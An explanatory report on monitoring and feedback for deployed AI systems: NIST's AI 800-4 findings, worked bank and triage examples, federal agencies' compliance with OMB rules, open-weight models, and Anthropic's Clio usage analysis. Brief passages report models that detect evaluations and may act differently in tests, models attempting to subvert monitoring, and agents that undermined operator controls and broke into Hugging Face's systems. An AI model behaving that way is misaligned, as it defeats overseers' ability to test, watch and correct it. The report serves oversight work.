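# Monitoring and Feedback Systems for Deployed AI, and How Far They Have Been Adopted

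## What monitoring and feedback mean once an AI system is in use

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, and what effects it has, once it is in use. The system might be a chatbot that answers customers, a program that ranks job applications, or an agent, which takes actions through tools such as a web browser. Monitoring alone only provides information. In a feedback loop, people use that information to report problems, investigate the causes, correct the system or the rules around it, and check that the correction worked.

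Deployment includes internal use as well as public release, so a company that trains a model and lets its own engineers work with it every day has deployed it. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses a model in its own work or service is a deployer. They are often separate companies, and each sees things the other cannot.

Engineers monitored running software long before chatbots existed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that by 2008 software developers had begun to settle on DevOps, which builds automated checks into every stage of a program's life. A version for machine learning followed, but they say these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need. The document, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-4, defines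 monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of a system in at least partial working operation. This definition is broad enough to include a single field study or a log that nobody reads.

### A bank chatbot that quotes the wrong fee

A hypothetical example shows what the loop involves. A bank runs a customer-service chatbot on an outside developer's model, and the chatbot looks up its answers in a store of the bank's documents. On 1 March the bank raises its fee for transfers abroad from £5 to £8. An employee adds the new price list to the store but forgets to delete the old one. From then on the chatbot usually quotes £8 but sometimes £5.

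The bank could find the error within days by comparing a weekly sample of conversations with the current price list, but a month may pass if it relies on customers to spot the difference on their statements. The time between an event and its discovery by someone able to act on it is called the detection lag, and the bank could have prevented every wrong quotation given in that period.

Once someone notices a problem, the report has to reach people who can act on it. A call-centre worker who hears three complaints about transfer fees may file them under "fees", where the team that runs the chatbot never looks, so the reports don't reach that team even though nobody hid them. Practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted said that even after a monitor flags an anomaly, it is often unclear what the plan is.

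Investigation is hard because several causes would produce the same symptom. The old price list is one. The developer might have updated the model overnight, so that it now uses a different one of two conflicting documents, or customers might have started to phrase the question in a new way. To tell these causes apart, the bank needs a record of the question, the documents the chatbot retrieved and the version of the model that answered. It may well have no record of the model version.

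To correct the error, the bank sends fee questions to human staff until it has deleted the old list, and it refunds the customers it misled. If the investigation shows that nobody was in charge of removing outdated documents, the bank also has to change its rules so that someone is.

Finally, the bank checks the repair, and one correct answer is weak evidence that it worked. Suppose the chatbot got 2% of fee questions wrong and each answer is independent of the others. A tester who asks 50 questions will see no error with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one error, the tester has to ask 149 questions. Confirming a repair takes even more, because the bank needs about 1,500 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate has fallen below 0.2%. Few people would type that many questions by hand, so in practice the bank would automate the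 test or keep monitoring live conversations for some weeks.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers commonly test their models before release. Rao and colleagues consider these tests valuable but object that most take place in controlled environments, which leave out much of what happens in use.

Testing can miss failures partly because the same model can give different answers to the same input. More than a third of testers who tried the bank's chatbot 50 times would see no failures, just by luck. The problem is worse for agents, which take many steps, because an early difference can change the rest of the task.

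Conditions also change after testing. No test before 1 March could have caught the bank's error, because the £8 fee did not exist yet. Testers can only write the questions they think of, while customers bring their own misunderstandings and purposes. Vendors also keep adding features to products already in use. One participant in NIST's workshops pointed out that the stakes depend on who ends up using a system, for instance children or doctors. Among the problems reported after deployment, Rao and colleagues cite a real case similar to the bank's, in which Air Canada was liable for bad advice that its chatbot gave a passenger.

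Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, according to a 2025 paper by Needham and others. Rao and colleagues cite this finding and say it raises the suspicion that such models operate differently in tests than in real use. A model that detects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but a tester who cannot rule out a difference has less reason to expect good results to carry over.

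Monitoring does not fully solve the problem. Rao and colleagues also record the worry that a system could change its behaviour when it detects a monitor, and they list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring systems in use. But live use supplies real requests rather than imitations. It also improves the next round of tests. Once the bank has seen two price lists conflict, it can add that situation to the checks it runs before every update.

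### When quality control becomes a safeguard for society

The bank could complete all five steps and improve its chatbot without telling anyone. But customers who never checked their statements would not learn that they had a claim, another bank with the same weakness would get no warning, and regulators would still not know how often chatbots misquote prices. This is legitimate quality control. It becomes a safeguard for society when the information reaches people outside both the bank and the chatbot's developer who can act on it, such as a regulator that can order refunds or another deployer that can check its own system.

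Companies have reasons to withhold such information. Workshop participants told NIST that organisations lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Some of this reluctance is legitimate, since chat logs contain personal data. Companies may also look less hard for problems if they must publish whatever they find.

Outsiders can find problems in deployed systems without the developers' help, and their findings can lead to fixes. In an early example, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit *Gender Shades* found that the performance of commercial face-analysis systems differed with people's gender and skin type. IBM responded by updating its systems to reduce the bias. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and also found marked differences between demographic groups.

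Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, used both audits to argue for continuous government testing of deployed systems, which would provide ongoing information where an audit provides only a snapshot. Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly over time, which makes it possible to notice change. NIST's later definition blurs this distinction.

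Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI so that they can fit the measurements to the decisions they face, train staff who understand the technology, and depend less on outside suppliers. They accepted that universities or companies could do some of the work, provided that governments set the objectives and kept the core data and tools. They suggested starting with small pilots, including one to track concrete cases of harm from AI systems nationally. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new systems would keep surprising officials, who would respond with hurried laws, while private money would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

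Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to examine commercially available AI systems, with no more access to company information than an ordinary customer could expect. That works for a face-recognition product on sale, but it would reveal almost nothing about a model that only the developer's own staff use, or about a test that goes wrong before release. This limit looks more serious in 2026 than it did in 2021.

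### What NIST found in 2026

Five years later, the US government's most systematic survey of the subject, AI 800-4, was still mostly a list of difficulties. NIST's AI centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 participants. These figures add up to 216, but AI 800-4 also gives a total of over 250. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the material from the papers and workshops into six categories of monitoring. The table pairs concerns from AI 800-4 with what they might mean for the invented bank.

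| Category | A concern in AI 800-4 | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Detecting when a model has become stale | Share of fee answers that match the current price list |
| Operational | Speed on given hardware, and time out of service | Waiting times on busy days |
| Human factors | Changes in how people behave because they use the system | Customers who stop reading the official price list |
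| Security | Attempts by a model to subvert its monitoring | Tricks that make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance |
| Compliance | Use that breaks the organisation's or the model company's policies | Fee answers that breach consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Groups that suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events | Wrong transfer fees that fall mainly on migrants who send money home |

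The last category is narrower than its name suggests. Rao and colleagues cover only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out indicators for society as a whole, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. The bank's overcharged migrants therefore fall within its scope, but the effect of chatbots on employment in banking does not, and an organisation could do everything in the table well without measuring it.

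Some difficulties recur whatever one is trying to monitor, and Rao and colleagues put them in five groups:

- Trusted methods and tools: practitioners lack agreed standards, and a measure that suits one use may not suit another.
- Visibility and transparency: developers and deployers each hold partial information, and employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see.
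- Pace of change: products change quickly, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as the number of users grows.
- Incentives and organisational culture: competition rewards speed, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. One participant complained that studies can wait months for internal approval.
- Resource requirements: monitoring costs money and computing power, and qualified staff are hard to find.

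People in the field agree that monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own March 2026 summary, describes monitoring in the AI sector as "a vast and fragmented space".

AI 800-4 records what practitioners find difficult, based on notes rather than recordings, and does not test any monitoring method. The number of comments on a topic reflects what participants were thinking about, but is little guide to how common or harmful a problem is. Human factors, for example, took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. The literature review includes no papers after June 2025, so it does not cover what happened with agents in 2026. The workshop comments are still good evidence for the narrower claim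 that the field has no settled methods, because they come from the people who would be using them.

NIST later planned to examine how monitoring, logging and information sharing need to change for AI incidents, and to write guidance based on what it finds, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It was still deciding what the guidance should contain.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the text reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, except in documents already issued. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explained that SI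 covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, although "superintelligence" in other debates means a system far more capable than any human. The order also called for a proposed legal definition of SI within 60 days.

The centre behind AI 800-4 has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone searching for its work has to try both safety and standards terms.

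### How far a monitoring system has got

Announcements about monitoring are easy to mistake for monitoring. Five stages of adoption help to keep them apart:

1. Proposed: somebody has described a system, and no institution has committed itself to it.
2. Adopted on paper: a law, a company policy or official guidance exists, without evidence that anyone carries it out.
3. Operating: people are collecting measurements or reports.
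4. Producing public data: outsiders can read the results.
5. Shown to have changed a system or a rule: a documented correction followed from what the monitoring found.

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal for continuous government monitoring was at the first stage when they published it, and NIST's plans for new guidance on logging are at that stage now. NIST's face-recognition tests produced public data. The stages do not always come in order. *Gender Shades* led IBM to change its product, although it was a single audit with no permanent institution behind it, and the bank could repair its chatbot every week without publishing anything. Showing that the fifth stage was reached requires the most careful evidence, since a company may have been about to make the change anyway.

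The conclusions that monitoring can support depend on the setting as much as the stage. In public use, people or organisations outside the developer work with the system. In internal use, the developer's own staff use it for their work. In testing, including evaluations during training, the purpose is to learn about the system. A test with some safeguards switched off can show that a model is capable of a harmful action, but not how often customers will encounter it. Internal use involves real work, but usually by expert staff with unusual access. Only public use shows how the system performs for customers, though each observer tends to see only a small part of that use.

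Harm can cross these boundaries. In October 2026 NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices concern agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operator's controls. They count as adopted only on paper until a developer demonstrably follows them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected that the practices chiefly address organisations that train or test agents. One victim of such an incident in 2026 was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which by his account was doing neither when a developer's agents reached its systems. He has security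 services to sell, but the gap he describes is real, because the developer's test resulted in a break-in at Hugging Face.

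## Deciding who watches what

Several organisations are usually involved between the training of a model and its use, and each keeps different records. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) traces this chain from developers to hosts, which run models on their servers, then to firms that build applications with the models, and finally to users. It also includes affected people who may never use the system, such as a rejected job applicant who knows the outcome but may not know that a program sorted the applications.

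One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and provides the application. In other cases, different companies fill these roles. The FBI's chief AI officer, quoted in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), gets models through several cloud providers, which puts a host between the bureau and the developers. When a developer's own staff use an unreleased model, one company holds nearly everything in the table below, and outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish.

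| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see | What it gains or loses by looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, test results, changes between versions; requests, if it also hosts the model | What happened to people after they got an answer | Gains a better product; may create evidence against itself |
| Cloud host | Which customer sent how many requests, when, and to which model | What the application is for, and whether its answers did harm | Can catch abuse; may lose customers who expect confidentiality |
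| Application builder | Its own instructions to the model, users' inputs, the answers, complaints | What changed inside the model | Can repair its product; a small firm may have nobody to spare |
| Deployer | Which decisions relied on the system, and often how they turned out | The model's workings, and other deployers' experience | Fewer errors; may discover its own liability |
| User | One answer, and what they did with it | How often the system fails | Can correct their own case; spends time on a report that may go nowhere |
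| Independent auditor | Public information and whatever a company or a law opens up | Most usage logs | Gains fees and reputation; may lose a client by finding fault |
| Government | Surveys, and whatever companies must or choose to submit | Anything it does not know to ask for | Can prevent repeated harm; spends staff time, and may embarrass itself if it is the deployer |

The parties with the most detailed logs often learn the least about what happened afterwards. A host may see that someone asked about chest pain at 3 a.m., but only the hospital finds out whether that person had a heart attack.

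### Joining three kinds of information

With a third author, Stein and Dunlop turned this map into a case for government action. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort the information that exists after deployment into three kinds:

- Model integration and use: which applications and industries rely on a model, and how heavily. Hosts usually hold this.
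- Application use: what people do with a product, for example whether they use it to screen CVs. Application builders usually hold this.
- Incidents and impacts: harms, near misses and slower effects on society. These come mostly from observing the people affected.

To trace a harm to its cause, someone has to combine all three kinds of information. Suppose that applicants with foreign names complain of unexplained rejections from many employers. An investigator could learn from usage records that those employers rank CVs with AI products, and from integration records that most of the products run on the same model. The model would then be a plausible common cause, and the investigator could test it with identical CVs under different names. Stein and colleagues also use "interconnected" monitoring to mean linking such findings to a particular remedy.

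Records can be joined only if they share details. Nobody can match a complaint to a host's logs if it names a product but no date or model version. However, more precise matching would make it easier to reconstruct what one person typed. Companies also have a commercial reason to resist joining records, because competitors could use figures on AI use by industry to find gaps in the market.

Stein and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test whether joined records prevent harm. They rely on other industries, where the evidence is encouraging but mixed. Hospital incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow the report, and accident investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. They made four recommendations to governments, which have taken them up unevenly:

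1. *Give priority to incident reporting, with causal links to AI use.* This has gone furthest in law. The EU's AI Act already required documentation of serious incidents when they wrote, and California has since passed a reporting law for developers of the most capable models.
2. *Set up ways to gather information, by agreement, by law or through outside researchers.* US federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI uses, a duty older than the paper, and in 2026 many added entries on how they manage risk. The inventories leave out private use.
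3. *Request specific data and build the capacity to analyse it.* Stein and colleagues suggested figures such as the volume of requests by industry. The US rules described below bind agencies as buyers and users, and do not make hosts supply such figures.
4. *Support technical methods that make AI use visible, such as watermarks, identifiers for agents and activity logs.* NIST's planned guidance on logging would belong here.

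### A triage tool that starts to miss urgent cases

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department uses a triage tool. A nurse types notes on each arriving patient, and the tool suggests how urgent the case is. A small firm built the tool on a developer's model, which a cloud company hosts. In the second week of June, the tool begins to rate some urgent patients as routine. The hospital had introduced a longer admission form that Monday, and the cloud company had switched to a new version of the model on Wednesday.

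| Party | The fact it holds | What would bring the fact to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The new version leaves out more detail when it condenses long notes | A contract term requiring notice of model changes and known limitations |
| Cloud host | The minute at which requests moved to the new version | A version number attached to every answer |
| Application builder | Its instructions make the model summarise the notes before rating them | A right for the hospital to see instructions, filters and logs |
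| Hospital | Which "routine" patients turned out to need urgent treatment | A duty to return outcomes to the firm, without names |
| Nurse | The ratings look wrong for elderly patients with long histories | An incident form that asks whether AI was involved |
| Auditor | A method for replaying old cases on both versions | A right of access written into the contracts |
| Regulator | Similar reports from other hospitals | A legal duty to report serious failures |

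Even a hospital that records every outcome would struggle to notice the change by itself. If it treats 35 urgent patients a week and the tool normally underrates 4% of them, chance alone would produce four or more misses in about one week out of twenty. If the error rate triples to 12%, the hospital should expect about four misses a week, so one bad week proves little. But if the firm serves 20 hospitals of that size and all of them return their outcomes, the expected total rises from 28 misses a week to 84, too large a rise to be chance. Comparing hospitals also helps identify the cause, since a rise at all 20 points to the new model version, while a rise at only one points to that hospital's new form.

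Guidance for public buyers includes terms of this kind. In memorandum M-25-21 (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) encourages federal agencies to document an AI product's known limitations, consider contract terms on performance monitoring, and require enough evaluation after purchase. A later memorandum, M-26-04, concerns political neutrality rather than safety, but it covers information the triage investigation would need. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose the instructions and filters it adds. The Pentagon's templates acknowledge that what a contractor can disclose depends on its place in the supply chain and its relationship with the developer. The triage firm cannot pass on a warning it never received, so it needs a notice clause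 in its own contract with the host or developer. These federal terms do not bind private hospitals. In Europe, the AI Act places monitoring duties directly on providers and deployers.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, had no way to identify which medical records AI had helped to write. Its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined two general-purpose chat tools that staff use with patient information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that 79 of 135 sampled instructions that staff had shared with each other were clinical, mostly for drafting notes.

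VA OIG then searched the patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence that the tools were safe, because staff could file an error under the patient's outcome without naming the tool, and the form had no category for AI. The patient-safety centre had asked for one in 2025 but received no formal decision. The inspectors also cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found invented material at a rate of 1.5% and rated 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

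An early warning from the outside inspectors in January 2026 led the VA to give patient-safety staff a seat on an AI committee and start work on adding an AI category to the reporting system. The VA aims to finish the wider repairs by April 2027, but it is not yet any better able to trace an error.

### Companies, auditors and governments as monitors

Companies that monitor their own systems have the best access to them and usually know them best, but they also decide how thoroughly to monitor. Stein and colleagues point to research on drug safety in which studies funded by manufacturers after a drug's release were often of low quality, and warn that the same could happen with AI without suitable incentives. A company that monitors itself also bears the cost, which is easier for a large developer than for a triage firm with a handful of engineers.

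Independent auditors have less reason than a developer to hide faults, provided the developer does not control their fees, but they also have less access. Researchers have assembled ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them, but these volunteers may be unusual, and people may behave differently when they know others will read their chats. An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices sees far more but depends on the developer's cooperation.

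Governments can compel disclosure and compare companies. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment firms and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys, and Stein and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. But officials have to know enough to ask for the right figures, and voluntary schemes reveal the most about the companies friendliest to the government. Commercial interests can also conflict with public safety when governments promise companies full confidentiality. Stein and Dunlop add that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, so the state's power to compel disclosure is also a reason to restrict what it collects.

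Since only companies hold the logs, they will have to do most of the detailed monitoring. Auditors are better suited to checking samples of the companies' monitoring, and governments to collecting reports of serious incidents and aggregate figures. An inspector general has some of these advantages combined, because the office has access to internal systems but is not responsible for the project it examines. The VA's inspector general, for example, could search the department's safety reports, which no university researcher could have done.

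### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to monitor and correct. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run a copy. The developer gets no record of how copies on other people's machines are used and cannot withdraw them. It can publish a corrected version or a warning, but people running the old copy may never see either.

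The loss of visibility depends on where the copy runs. Many organisations run open models through a cloud company or on rented servers, where, as Stein and colleagues point out, a host still receives and processes the requests. Hosts can therefore count use, cut off an abusive customer, and perhaps stop offering a faulty version. Visibility is lost on private hardware, where the information would be split among thousands of small operators, some with good reason to keep it secret.

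Deployers can still log their own use of an open model, victims can still report harm, and governments can still survey businesses. Investigators can look for a model's outputs online, although a watermark helps only if the operator has not removed it. Open weights also make it easier to test the exact version involved in an incident, because anyone can do so, even years later, and no developer can change that version in the meantime. If the triage firm had run an open model on the hospital's own servers, the hospital could have kept every log and ruled out an unannounced update.

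Federal agencies may come to depend on this kind of arrangement. The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended open models as a cheaper option that agencies can host themselves, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. An agency that hosted its own model would take on the host's share of the monitoring as well as its own.

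### The US government as a deployer

Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). OMB's memo M-25-21 imposes its strictest duties on "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can count as high-impact even if a person checks the decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening job applicants and identifying criminal suspects.

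For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system and complete an impact assessment before deployment, train operators, provide human oversight and appeals, collect feedback, and monitor the system for as long as they use it. Monitoring consists of testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", and must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or how people use it. Agencies must also mitigate the problems they find. The monitoring clause sets no interval between reviews and no maximum error rate, and it does not require agencies to publish their results.

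Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI function concerned. The rules do not apply to intelligence agencies or limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after a written risk assessment.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended anything that fell short. The VA filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA's spokesperson said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce,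 and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor AI uses labeled high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy removed this duty for some uses by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The VA's chat tools had never been labeled high-impact. VA leaders compared them to search engines, but VA OIG rejected the comparison because the tools compose new text that can end up in a patient's record. The VA could therefore complete its entries for 90 listed uses while chatbot drafting went unmonitored.

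Some reclassifications are surely right, since a tool that only searches documents may decide nothing. The hard cases depend on what counts as a "principal basis". In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026). But if a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 480, even though the recruiter might formally make every decision. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. By September its inspector general had called for better classification (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

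The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the update with the January version. The border agency had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency had moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. DHS also upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact. According to the updated inventory, a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year before the public version listed it as in use. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* explained that a new DHS directive in September 2026 gave the department's chief AI officer power to waive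 any of the directive's requirements, subject to law and government-wide policy.

Agencies write these inventories themselves, and a completed entry for "monitoring" does not prove that anyone monitors. Inspectors who look at the underlying files provide better evidence, and they have found gaps. In February 2026, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adopted a policy that requires it to track and monitor its AI uses and independently review every high-impact one. Yet ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general found gaps in five deployed high-impact uses that help the agency select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November. The January inventory listed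 nine deployed high-impact uses at the FBI, none of which had met any of the requirements. FedScoop later found that the Justice Department had still not posted an update.

Monitoring also needs people. An official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026). Pentagon guidelines from 2021 encourage real-time monitoring. When GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Pentagon division that helps teach those guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

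## Measuring how AI is used while protecting privacy

A reviewer who read one conversation a minute, eight hours a day, would need about eight working years to read a million. Popular chatbots handle far more than that, and users type in medical histories, business plans and marital troubles that they never meant a developer's staff to read. Developers have therefore begun to have AI models read the conversations and to show their analysts only descriptions of large groups of them. The resulting figures cover public use, mostly by individual consumers, and are little help in understanding how developers' own staff use unreleased models.

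### How Clio turns conversations into groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, published the first full design of this kind, which they built at Anthropic to study conversations with its model Claude. Suppose a tenant gives her name and village, describes the mould in her flat, and asks for a letter to her landlord. Clio would process the conversation in five steps:

1. *Extracting features.* A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so the answer might be "write to a landlord about damp". Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
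2. *Grouping.* Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. *Dropping small groups.* Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. One person who wrote 500 letters to landlords would not make a group.
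4. *Summarising.* A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
5. *Checking privacy.* A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information. This includes details that would identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people.

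Clio then arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst might see a group called "Draft letters about housing repairs", with its size and the languages people used, but could not read the letters themselves. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

When Anthropic looks for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace a group back to particular accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic assures users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that its employees have no access to raw conversations, but this applies to research on broad patterns, not to safety investigations.

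Clio has also led to corrections through its use in safety investigations. It grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic investigated the accounts, found that they were acting together, and banned them. Clio also exposed faults in the automatic filters that look for harmful conversations. The filters wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The bans put Clio at the fifth stage of adoption, where monitoring has changed something, though the evidence is Anthropic's own account.

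### How well the method works

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, which they had Claude write so that the subjects were known in advance. Clio matched 94% to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about disturbing subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlap between the topics and to poor test data, since Claude tended to avoid writing such conversations.

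Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the user's requests from a long conversation. Summaries were slightly more accurate for conversations that Anthropic's filters had flagged than for randomly chosen ones, so the lower score on the artificial set may understate how well Clio handles harmful material.

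Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by having a model grade the data from 5,000 conversations at successive stages of processing. Information that could identify a person or a small group appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final descriptions of groups of conversations. The grading model was right 98% of the time on a separate test set. But models do the summarising, checking and grading, so an identifying detail that one misses may get past the others too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated.

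### Outside researchers use Clio

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and tried it with outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The teams wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, but it could not stop them from publishing inconvenient findings. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Anthropic has released the aggregate data, so the pilot has reached the fourth stage.

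The pilot showed that results depend heavily on how a question is worded. If researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one, even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a question about users' attitudes to running. Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading groups.

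Normally a researcher would catch such errors by reading some of the conversations, but the privacy rules forbid it. The teams instead tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

Clio's descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm, because its instructions favour naming harm clearly. For example, it can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to conversation topics, not to judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Anthropic therefore advises strongly against using group size to measure how common a harm is. To estimate prevalence, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and including an option such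 as "nothing notable" in questions about problems.

Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the material it planned to publish. They identified no one but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) uses tests on a local copy of Clio to dispute its privacy claims, and does not treat the audit as conclusive.

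### What developers have published

Anthropic uses the same system for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work and other purposes. Earlier editions each used a one-week sample. The March 2026 edition used conversations from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026), and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports a sample of one million conversations.

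The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), draws on continuous daily sampling, though its main text gives no total number of conversations. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, the share of tax questions was eight times its May average.

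For the same report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of the respondents' own sessions. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most of their work tasks by then. The respondents are not representative of workers in general. Around 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

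How often people use AI for a task does not show how much the task matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a study of 207,049 sessions, in which data analysis accounted for 33.7%, but surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

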